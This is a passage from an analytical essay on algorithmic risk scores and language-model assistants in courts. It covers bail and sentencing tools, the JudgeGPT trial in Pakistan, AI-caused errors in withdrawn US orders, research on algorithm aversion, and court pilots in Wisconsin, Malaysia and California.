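Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied that extra information in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using the decisions of 62 bail judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

The researchers used the random assignment of cases to make the comparison fair. As in the New York study, they looked at how people released by more lenient judges behaved to help estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

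The researchers then went through case reports to collect details the tool didn't use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. When they trained models to predict each group's decisions, adding these details improved the predictions for the better judges but not for the worse ones. The better judges were significantly less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to detain people from out of state, although an out-of-state address barely predicts trouble.

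This fits the distinction between U, the useful information that only the judge sees, and ε, the noise that sways her. An out-of-state address looks like a reason to expect someone to flee, which may be why it misleads judges. With only 62 judges, the evidence is suggestive, as the two reviewers say. Still, it makes both banning overrides and allowing them without limit look unwise, since a ban would waste the better judges' knowledge and unlimited overrides would let the other judges do harm.

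### Virginia and the older studies

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Judges were more lenient than it advised for reasons related to age, marriage and employment. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied, which may reflect bias.

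Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. That is roughly the tradeoff the legislature wanted. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't solve the selective labels problem.

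The tool's influence on sentences also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is not a serious problem here. I agree that it counts against the fear that judges will defer to the tool more and more. But the decline should worry supporters of these tools, since a tool that judges increasingly ignore can't do much good. It is unclear whether the judges had learned when to distrust the advice or had lost interest in it.

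Older studies, taken together, look more favorable because they link risk tools to less incarceration and less reoffending, and few reforms reduce both. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, according to the same review. If a court had locked up 40% of defendants without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30%. If 30% had reoffended, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27%.

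Viljoen's team rated the strength of this evidence as low, however, because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Studies in this field often compare a court before and after it adopted a tool, but courts usually make other changes at the same time. Dane County adopted the PSA as part of a package of reforms. Shortly beforehand, a new rule had cut the average time people spent in jail before a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. The county also expanded text-message reminders of court dates and made substantial use of citations instead of arrests. A before-and-after study could have credited the PSA with the effects of all these changes. The randomized trial avoided this problem because the reforms applied equally to odd and even case numbers.

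In a separate review of 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues (2024) found little evidence that risk tools made racial disparities better or worse, but they also found few high-quality studies.

### Judges who learn during a trial

Randomizing cases has a weakness when the same judge decides both the cases with scores and the cases without them. Hanson told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he felt he was getting better at guessing the scores they had withheld. To the extent he was right, the cases without scores no longer showed how a judge decides without the tool.

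Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that such a trial can confuse:

- The **immediate effect** compares a judge's first use of the tool with never using it.
- The **habituation effect** compares using it all along with using it for the first time.
- The **global effect** compares using it all along with never using it, so it equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
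- The **skilling effect** compares a judge who has just lost the tool after long use with one who never had it.

Suppose a judge makes 20 errors per 100 cases on his own, 18 when he first gets the tool and 15 after a year of using it. The immediate effect is 2 fewer errors, the habituation effect is 3 fewer, and the global effect is 5 fewer. Suppose also that the year has taught him which facts matter, so he now makes only 17 errors when someone takes the tool away. A trial that withholds the scores in half of his cases would then compare 15 with 17 and find a benefit of 2, when the real benefit of adopting the tool is 5. If relying on the tool had instead dulled his judgment, so that he made 22 errors without it, the same trial would find a benefit of 7. (For simplicity, this treats seeing the scores in half of his cases as equivalent to seeing them in all.)

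The Dane County result could therefore be too low or too high. Imai's team tested whether the scores in one case affected decisions in later cases and found no sign of it, but they acknowledged that the test might miss a real effect. The problem also arises outside courts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they use a tool.

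Their solution is to randomize the judges. Some would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, some would start using it at different times, and some would stop at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users measures habituation, and comparing judges who have just lost the tool with those who never had it measures the change in skill. The estimates are less precise than those from a simpler trial, and the design needs many judges. A state with a hundred bail judges could use it, but Dane County couldn't have, because one commissioner heard nearly every case there.

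The design also assumes that nobody changes the tool during the trial, but under the gradual plan, maintainers release a new version after every correction cycle. If errors fall, the repair may have worked, or the judges may have become better at using the tool. A court could separate these effects by keeping some randomly chosen judges on the old version for a few months.

### Overrides as a safeguard

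Hanson rejected about a quarter of the risk score recommendations he saw, and judges in Virginia and in the study of 62 judges also often departed from the advice. Supervision therefore limits both the harm and the good that a risk score can do.

The override formula implies that repairing a tool may not improve decisions if the judge keeps overriding it as often. A judge can't correct more errors than the tool makes, so h can't be larger than W. If she overrides more than twice as often as the tool is wrong, she makes the results worse even if she catches every error. Suppose repairs cut the wrong recommendations from 200 to 100 per 1,000, while she keeps overriding 300. Even if she corrects all 100 errors, she also replaces 200 correct recommendations with wrong ones, so she ends up with 200 errors instead of the tool's 100. She would have to override less as the tool improved, and she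 can only do that sensibly if someone tells her how accurate the current version is.

Maintainers also can't treat each override as a report of a failure. In the example with random overrides, 240 of the 300 would reject correct recommendations. Written reasons would help. If a judge writes that the defendant threatened a witness, maintainers learn that the tool lacks that information. They can check other reasons, such as that the defendant lives in another state, against past cases before changing a weight.

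A court could also show each judge how her overrides turned out. She would learn which people she released against the tool's advice were arrested again, but not which people she detained needlessly. Unless the court estimates the number of needless detentions, this feedback will tend to make judges harsher.

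## Whether a language-model assistant helps judges, and whether they catch its errors

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.86 million cases were pending in its trial courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built for these courts, and a trial of it with 1,559 judges. They report that judges who learned to use the tool used it often, and that courts with more of these judges resolved more cases without drawing more appeals. The evidence that judges used the tool is good, but the evidence that it helped courts resolve more cases is weaker than it looks. The trial also didn't measure whether the tool's answers were correct.

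### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes. Most of the rulings come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges already use when writing judgments. The software cuts each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighboring passages overlap by 128 tokens so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.

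One judge asked JudgeGPT whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The software first turns such a question into search terms, perhaps "plaintiff", "personal appearance" and "family court". It then ranks the passages with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. For passages of equal length, the usual version of the formula is

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / (f(t) + k)

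where the sum runs over the search terms t, f(t) is how often a term occurs in the passage, k is a setting, and IDF(t) is larger for terms that few passages contain. Rare terms therefore count for more, and repetition counts for less and less. With k at 1.2, a common choice, a passage that mentions a term ten times gets less than twice the credit of one that mentions it once.

The language model receives the ten best passages, roughly 20 pages of text, along with the question and instructions that the judge can't see. It is instructed to rely on the supplied material and current Pakistani law, and to "only cite cases given to you." The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the source. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), she can also open the full text of the judgments.

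This is retrieval-augmented generation, which should make invented citations rarer but can still miss or misread a case. If the leading case on family suits uses the term "recognized agent" but not "personal appearance", a keyword search might rank it too low to retrieve, and the model would answer without it. A rule might be in one passage and its exception in the next, so the search might return only the rule. A passage that records the losing lawyer's argument can read like a statement of the law once the software has separated it from the rest of the judgment. The rulings end in 2024, so the tool will miss later ones unless someone adds them.

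### Who got the tool and how much they used it

The trial gave 1,197 judges the tool and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures, homework and a final project. The course warned about bias and invented citations, and judges practiced checking answers against their sources. Another 180 judges got the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 got only the general course.

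The targeted course greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. After 40 weeks, judges who took it had each logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of this use was homework, and the organizers had promised to invite the most engaged 1% of judges to a symposium in Zurich. But the gap kept growing long after the three-week course ended, so homework can't be the whole explanation.

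In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and detection software classified about 15% of the text in their judgments as AI-generated. The trial could therefore understate the benefit of having any AI at all, because it compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges found for themselves.

The random assignment was also more complicated than a simple division into three groups. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and the researchers assigned about half to start in March and the rest in September. All of them were due to get the tool and the targeted course. The judges without the tool seem to have come from a second round of recruitment, and they started in February 2025.

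Only 218 judges took the targeted course at the same time as that control group. They were 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to be frequent users of AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 21 points for the judges who started in March 2024, but that may be because the first judges to volunteer were keener on AI.

Use of JudgeGPT later fell from 692 people in March 2025 to 234 of the 1,531 account holders in May 2026. Those who stopped using it may have lost interest or moved to newer chatbots. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that GPT-4 predates today's reasoning models and calls the trial's productivity gains "likely a floor." A newer model would probably write better answers, but the measured gain is a floor only if it is real.

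### Whether courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of cases that each district resolves in a year, but not the number for each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore worked out what share of each district's judges had started in March 2024 and fitted an equation of this form:

cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of trained judges (in 2024 only)

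The estimate of β, which also adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies, is 9,239. At the median level of exposure, a fifth of a district's judges had the tool and the targeted course, so the estimated gain is 0.2 × 9,239, or about 1,848 cases a year. That is 6.3% of the 29,200 cases the average district resolves. The calculation covers only the first 487 judges and one year of results.

Telkom University reports the 1,848 additional resolved cases a year as a 6.3% increase in the median district, but that percentage is relative to the mean, which a few very large districts pull upward. The median district resolves only 11,731 cases a year, so 1,848 more would be an increase of about 16%, which is a lot to expect from giving a fifth of the judges a chatbot.

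The gain per judge is even harder to believe. In their cost estimate, the researchers put it at 38.5 extra cases a month, a third more than the 115 that the average judge decides. From March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first group, there were about ten conversations per account each month, including homework. Each conversation would have had to lead to nearly four extra resolved cases on average. That seems unlikely, though it's possible because a judge can reuse a well-drafted order many times.

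Pakistan's district courts closed about 5.0 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023. Even if each of the 487 judges resolved 462 more cases a year, they would account for only about 225,000 of the additional 1.65 million, so most of the increase must have had another cause.

The equation can control for a national change that adds the same number of cases in every district. But a surge usually adds more cases in a large district than in a small one. If the surge was strongest where more judges had taken the course, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of it. Nationally, criminal closures rose by 82% and civil closures by 15%, and the estimated effect of the tool was also much larger for criminal cases. Using the number of trained judges instead of their share still gives a positive result, but it is only marginally significant with all the controls included.

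Randomization gives less protection here than one might expect, because chance decided which volunteers started first but not how many judges volunteered. For example, two districts might have 20 judges each. If ten volunteer in the first district and five of them start in March, its trained share is 25%. If two volunteer in the second and one starts in March, its share is 5%. An energetic chief judge might encourage colleagues to sign up for the course and also push them to clear old cases.

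The researchers checked for such problems. They found no significant differences beforehand between districts with many trained judges and those with few, and the estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out. A more convincing test would compare districts with the same share of volunteers, but their published equation doesn't make that comparison.

Their summary statistics also list a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, with no explanation of how a share could be greater than 1. This may be only a mistake in the table, since the main text uses plausible values. But if the analysis used the listed values, a few extreme districts could have produced the result.

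JudgeGPT may well have helped judges work faster. They reported no increase in working hours, and a chatbot can plausibly save time on editing and summarizing. But the 6.3% figure isn't a sound basis for deciding how many judges a court needs.

The same doubt applies to the estimated saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent on the tool. The estimate assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT can replace ten without it, and it leaves out the labor needed to build and support the software. The researchers say they observed no reduction in staff or budgets.

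### Whether the rulings got worse

Litigants filed about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to JudgeGPT, the estimated rate was lower by less than 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases, and this decline was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. These appeals went to other judges within the same district courts. Reversals by the High Courts would be more informative, but they may take years to appear.

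A stable appeal rate is weak evidence that rulings are correct. A losing party may lack the money to appeal or not notice the error. The rate also depends on which cases a court resolves. If a court resolves 10,000 cases and 194 lead to appeals, the rate is 19.4 per 1,000. If it then resolves another 630 uncontested cases and nobody appeals, the rate falls to 18.3, although the contested rulings are no better.

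The researchers also compared judges' writing before and after the courses, using about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted as coursework. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose the better opinion in pairs written by the same judge. It chose the later opinion in 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% in the control group. This analysis included only 259 judges, and a test of whether either form of access had any effect gave a p-value of 0.19, so the difference could be due to chance.

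To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers each rated 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. The model could therefore stand in for one lawyer almost as well as the other lawyer could. But random ratings would agree 50% of the time, so even the lawyers' ratings were a rough measure.

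The raters compared the opinions on clarity, concision, presentation of facts, and legal reasoning. They had only the two opinions, so one that misread a precedent could still win if it was well written. The model might also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, and the share of AI-generated text was about 9 percentage points higher among judges with the tool and targeted training. The model's overall agreement with the lawyers doesn't rule out this bias.

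Readability, length and the number of legal arguments did not change significantly either. The trial therefore found no sign that the writing in judgments got worse, but it provides little evidence about whether the judgments became less accurate.

### What judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by task. For the average judge, the results were:

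| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving existing text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding cases and statutes | 12% |
| Suggesting how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarizing or answering questions about a document | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

The targeted course shifted use toward editing and summarizing and away from general legal questions, though those questions remained the most common use. The shift is probably the trial's most useful finding for other courts, because a judge can compare an edited paragraph with her original in a minute but may need to do her own research to check the answer to a legal question.

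In about a fifth of requests, judges asked the tool to decide a case, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little direction. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that may have belonged to their father, then asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a suspect in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

A judge who asks such a question before forming her own view risks being swayed by the first answer, as Hochman described. If a fifth of the 377,721 prompts users sent between March 2024 and May 2026 were of this kind, there were about 75,000 such questions. Some were probably homework, and some judges may have made up their minds before asking.

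The model that sorted the conversations was given only what the judges had typed and was told to ignore what JudgeGPT might have replied, so this analysis could not show how often JudgeGPT was wrong. The published results do not test the claim in the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry that the system, especially when combined with training, is "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations."

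Measuring the assistant's error rate would not be very difficult. If lawyers graded 500 randomly chosen answers and found 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points. The researchers could also have planted mistakes in the homework and counted how many the judges found. Comparing those counts between the two courses would have shown whether training makes judges better at catching errors. The paper also doesn't report how often judges opened the footnotes, although the safeguard depends on their doing so.

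### Orders issued without the usual review

In 2025, American judges had to withdraw two orders that contained AI errors, which shows what can happen when nobody checks. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's chambers issued an opinion on June 30 in a securities case involving CorMedix. A law school intern had used AI in preparing it. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about the errors on July 22, and the court issued an order in response the next day, according to a letter to Neals from Senator Charles Grassley.

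Judge Henry Wingate's Mississippi order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025) quotes Wingate's explanation that the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant." That explanation is not very reassuring, because errors in an early draft can easily end up in the finished order.

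Between them, the two orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who weren't in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Someone checking the drafts against the statute and the case file could have caught all these errors.

Both judges said the orders had not gone through their chambers' usual review, Reuters (2025) reports. Neals called the release of his opinion "human error." These cases show that a draft can be released before the judge has reviewed it properly, even in a court with a review process. They don't show that judges overlook AI errors when they read carefully. A policy that relies on supervision also has to prevent drafts from being released without proper review.

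Litigants noticed the errors in both cases, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A defendant is likely to notice a false quotation attributed to him, but lawyers have little reason to report an error that helps their own client. The New Jersey opinion also stood for three weeks, during which lawyers in other cases could have relied on it.

People also make such mistakes in ordinary documents. For example, a footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals wrongly names Wingate as the judge in the New Jersey case. Two withdrawn orders aren't enough to estimate how often AI-assisted rulings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such rulings courts have issued or how many errors went unnoticed.

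### Which errors a check can find

Checking a citation can mean anything from confirming that a case exists to reading it in full. The difference matters in the contract suit, where the judge must decide whether the other side filed too late.

| Error | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | No court ever issued the ruling | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation | The ruling is real, but the quoted sentence isn't in it | Searching the ruling for the sentence |
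| Wrong fact | The draft gives the wrong date for the breach | Comparing the draft with the case file |
| Misread case | The quoted sentence is the losing lawyer's argument | Reading enough of the ruling to see who is speaking |
| Outdated case | A later statute shortened the deadline | Searching for later changes in the law |
| Missing case | A controlling ruling on late discovery of a breach isn't cited | Searching independently or reading the other side's brief |

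JudgeGPT's footnotes make it easy to spot an invented case or a false quotation. They can also reveal a misreading if the judge reads beyond the cited sentence. But like the links in Jessner's research tool, they can't lead the judge to a case the search missed, so a draft can omit that case and still pass every citation check.

Retrieval-augmented generation can therefore reduce a tool's errors without making the final rulings more accurate. In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and the judge checks every footnote by reading only the cited passage. She catches all the invented cases and false quotations but none of the other errors.

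| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 40 | 5 |
| False quotations | 20 | 5 |
| Misread cases | 20 | 20 |
| Missing cases | 20 | 20 |
| All wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the judge catches | 60 | 10 |
| Errors left | 40 | 40 |

Retrieval halves the number of wrong answers, but the same 40 errors get past the judge. The share she catches falls from 60% to 20%, even though she is just as careful as before. She saves time because she has fewer wrong answers to correct. A better search might also leave fewer cases missing, which would improve the final result. A court that counts only fake citations could not tell whether this had happened.

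The example also suggests that tests of human review should include several kinds of error. A judge who opened every footnote would catch every invented case but no missing ones, so a test that planted only one kind of error would give a misleading score.

Some chatbot answers have no citation to check. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford criticizes the "mistaken assumption" that chatbots are "a lookup engine for American English." A chatbot may give a judge a sensible definition of an ordinary word, but that doesn't establish how people use the word. To check, she would need dictionaries or a large sample of real usage, so the chatbot would have saved her little work.

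Opposing lawyers are probably the best safeguard against an AI draft that omits a relevant case, since each side has a reason to find the rulings that the other left out. If the plaintiff's brief relies on a ruling about late discovery of a breach and the AI's draft doesn't mention it, the judge can notice the omission without doing a new search. When one side has no lawyer, or nobody opposes the request, she has to do that search herself.

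## How early failures and mistrust shape what courts allow

Wu reports that the federal judge Julien Neals banned generative AI for legal research and drafting in his chambers after they issued an opinion with AI errors in 2025. The ban makes another such opinion less likely, but it also means his chambers won't learn whether a better tool, or a better way of checking one, would have worked. Other courts have responded to the risk of failure by adding warnings, limiting a tool to a few judges and tasks, or putting off new rules. Whether these responses are sensible depends partly on how closely people's trust follows a tool's performance, and experiments suggest that it often doesn't do so very closely.

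### What seeing an error does to trust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people used facts from business students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and then the true results. Another made its own predictions and then saw the results. A third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

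The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own only $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it. The same happened when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of those 741 people saw it do better.

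The effect isn't always large. In the biggest experiment, some participants believed the model was more likely than they were to get a prediction exactly right. Among them, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

People seem to hold errors against a model more than against themselves. In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results lowered participants' confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

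Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. Participants with no experience of the airline task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly. A court could tell judges the tool's error rate at the start to prevent this disappointment, but that may not be enough. When the same researchers told participants the model's error rate in a later experiment, most still rejected the model.

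*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings can both be right, because Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model perform. People may trust an algorithm too much before they are familiar with it, then too little once it has made a few ordinary mistakes.

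### Control over the output

In the later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 participants predicted the math percentiles of 20 high school students, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. That share was 76% when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and 73% when they could replace ten of the 20 predictions.

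Most people used this freedom sparingly. Those who could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. In another of the paper's experiments, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. People who could adjust the model also kept their confidence in it after it made mistakes.

A judge who may override a tool is in a similar position, so she is probably more willing to use it than the all-or-nothing bets in these experiments suggest. But the same sense of control could mislead her. Tolerating the model's errors was useful in the experiments because the model was better than the participants. If a tool is worse than the judge, the right to override it may lead her to keep using it when she should stop. Supervision could therefore make a tool more acceptable without making her better at catching its errors.

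### Errors at the start

Under the gradual plan, judges first use a tool when it is probably least reliable, which could be a bad time to form an opinion of it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, varied whether people saw an AI system's errors early or late. Subject experts who saw the errors early formed a poor first impression, which lowered their trust for the rest of the session. Experts who saw correct outputs first better adjusted their trust to what they saw later. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they couldn't recognize its errors.

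A judge may know contract law well enough to reject a tool over one bad answer, then accept an equally bad answer about pensions, which she knows less well. A laboratory session is much shorter than a court pilot, so it can't show whether her trust would recover over several months or after the tool is fixed. Still, the laboratory findings give courts a reason to run the first correction cycles on decided cases, before most judges see the tool.

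Telling judges what has changed might also help. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That was a fair view of a fixed formula, but it isn't true of a tool whose maintainers repair it after each failure.

### When caution is justified

Losing trust in a tool after it fails is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a vendor says that 5% of its tool's draft orders contain a serious error, and a judge finds one in the first ten drafts. This should barely change her view of the claim, because a tool with a 5% error rate will produce at least one bad draft in ten about 40% of the time. But if she found three bad drafts, she would have good reason to doubt the claim, because that would happen in only about one in 90 sets of ten drafts if the vendor were right.

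A court that drops a tool after its first error will lose many good tools. It will also keep some bad ones, because a tool that is wrong 20% of the time can still produce ten good drafts in a row.

| Court's rule | Chance of dropping a tool that is wrong 5% of the time | Chance of keeping a tool that is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it after any error in the first 10 drafts | 40% | 11% |
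| Drop it after 11 or more errors in the first 100 drafts | 1% | Under 1% |

The longer test is much better, but the worse tool would produce about 20 bad drafts before the court decides. This is another reason to test on decided cases.

The kind of error matters as well as the average. The model in Dietvorst's experiments erred because test scores and work experience don't determine how well a student will do, not because it had a defect that anyone could have removed. But a language-model assistant that cites a repealed deadline may repeat the error in every similar case, so a single failure of this kind can justify stopping the tool until the maintainers find the fault.

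Caution becomes aversion when a court keeps rejecting a tool despite good evidence that its judges make fewer serious errors with it. By that standard, it is hard to call Neals's ban irrational. His chambers had just released a draft without its usual review, and he had no evidence that AI was improving the chambers' work.

### Warnings about COMPAS in Wisconsin

Ferrari and colleagues say American courts are cautious partly because their early experience with risk tools raised concerns. They also mention decentralized court governance and an emphasis on due process as reasons.

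The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison.

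Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that they described groups rather than him. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but it required future presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry a written warning that made five points:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so the report can't explain how COMPAS weighs the facts.
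- The scores rest on group data and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk, the concern behind ProPublica's dispute with the company.
- The company designed it to help prison officials with decisions such as treatment and parole, not for sentencing.

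The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These criticisms are accurate and important, but it is unclear what a judge should do with them. The warning is the same whether the score is 2 or 9, so she can't use it to tell a wrong score from a right one. If she trusts every score a little less, she will discount the accurate ones too.

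The requirement of independent reasons has a similar problem. The score adds something only when the other reasons aren't enough to support the sentence, and the rule doesn't allow a sentence in that case. The rule makes more sense for decisions the court left open, such as the terms of supervision, where a score might help a judge decide how often someone should report.

Warnings also do little to fix a tool. Someone in Wisconsin could have tested COMPAS on local cases, and the court wrote that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. But it addressed its warning to sentencing judges, who could neither run that test nor change the formula.

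### A sentencing tool in Malaysia

In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. Claire Lim and Rachel Gong (2020) described it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courts*, a paper for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. The developer trained the software on the two states' cases from 2014 to 2019. Judges could depart from its recommendations.

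Lim and Gong thought five years of cases was a rather limited basis. The developer had also removed race from the data to reduce bias. Lim and Gong welcomed this but rightly didn't consider it a complete solution.

Such a tool is also hard to correct, because when a judge departs from its recommendation, it isn't clear which of them was wrong. Retraining it on the sentences judges impose would make it agree with them more often, but wouldn't necessarily make its recommendations fairer.

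### A narrow start in California

Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys are testing Learned Hand on civil motions. The court receives about 1.2 million cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, according to a press release from Learned Hand, so the pilot involves about 1% of its bench. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* puts the cost at roughly $314,000. Riverside County's agreement is for $10,000 and covers seven civil and probate attorneys.

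A small pilot limits how many people a fault can harm, and the compulsory review and editing of drafts is meant to reduce that number further. England's Ministry of Justice similarly plans to test AI assistants in the Crown Court in "highly controlled" environments before any wider use, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The assistants would summarize documents, research precedents and find cases ready for trial, but would have no role in decisions.

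Compulsory editing is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a judge can satisfy the rule by improving the wording of a draft that omits the controlling case. The rule would be more useful if she also had to record each error she corrected and its likely cause, so that maintainers could tell a wrong deadline from an awkward sentence.

Court officials describe the pilot inconsistently. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that the tool helps draft tentative rulings. *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (Daily Journal, 2026) quotes Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, as saying it is "not true" that judges use generative AI to draft orders. Riff may mean that the tool doesn't write orders on its own. The difference matters for evaluation because a tool that summarizes motions well may still draft rulings badly.

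Evidence about accuracy is even scarcer. Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says it tests the product for accuracy and bias, but it hadn't published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots in May 2026. The court reviews the tool every quarter and expects the same accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work from it as from law clerks. These expectations are reasonable, but they don't specify an error rate at which the tool would fail.

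Errors in other legal tools give some reason to ask for published tests of Learned Hand. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries, though both companies say they have improved their products considerably since. Learned Hand may do much better, but litigants can't know without such tests.

The Los Angeles contract also includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the plan would allow its use on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Slayton says the court won't extend the tool beyond civil cases until its leaders have evaluated it and are comfortable.

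Emails about the Riverside pilot suggest how such extensions might happen. Shlomo Klapper, the company's chief executive, proposed to start with one common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes." He asked the court to list the work "that generate[s] the most pain." For criminal cases, court officials suggested tasks with the largest paper records, including death penalty petitions and parole revocations.

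That is a natural way to look for time savings but a poor way to decide where supervision will work, because a judge is least likely to notice an omission when the record is too long for her to read. Jason Galkin, Riverside's chief executive, says the court has no set criteria for expansion and doesn't yet know whether it will expand.

### Rules that lag behind use

A Northwestern University survey that Wu describes suggests that many judges have started using AI without waiting for formal pilots. Of the 112 federal judges who responded, more than 60% had used one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work at least once. Around 22%, or about 25 judges, used AI daily or weekly.

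If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for the second figure would be about eight percentage points. Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond, and the first figure includes anyone who tried a tool once. The survey can't give a precise rate, but it shows that AI use isn't limited to a few enthusiasts. Wu adds that individual courts and judges have often decided for themselves whether to adopt these tools.

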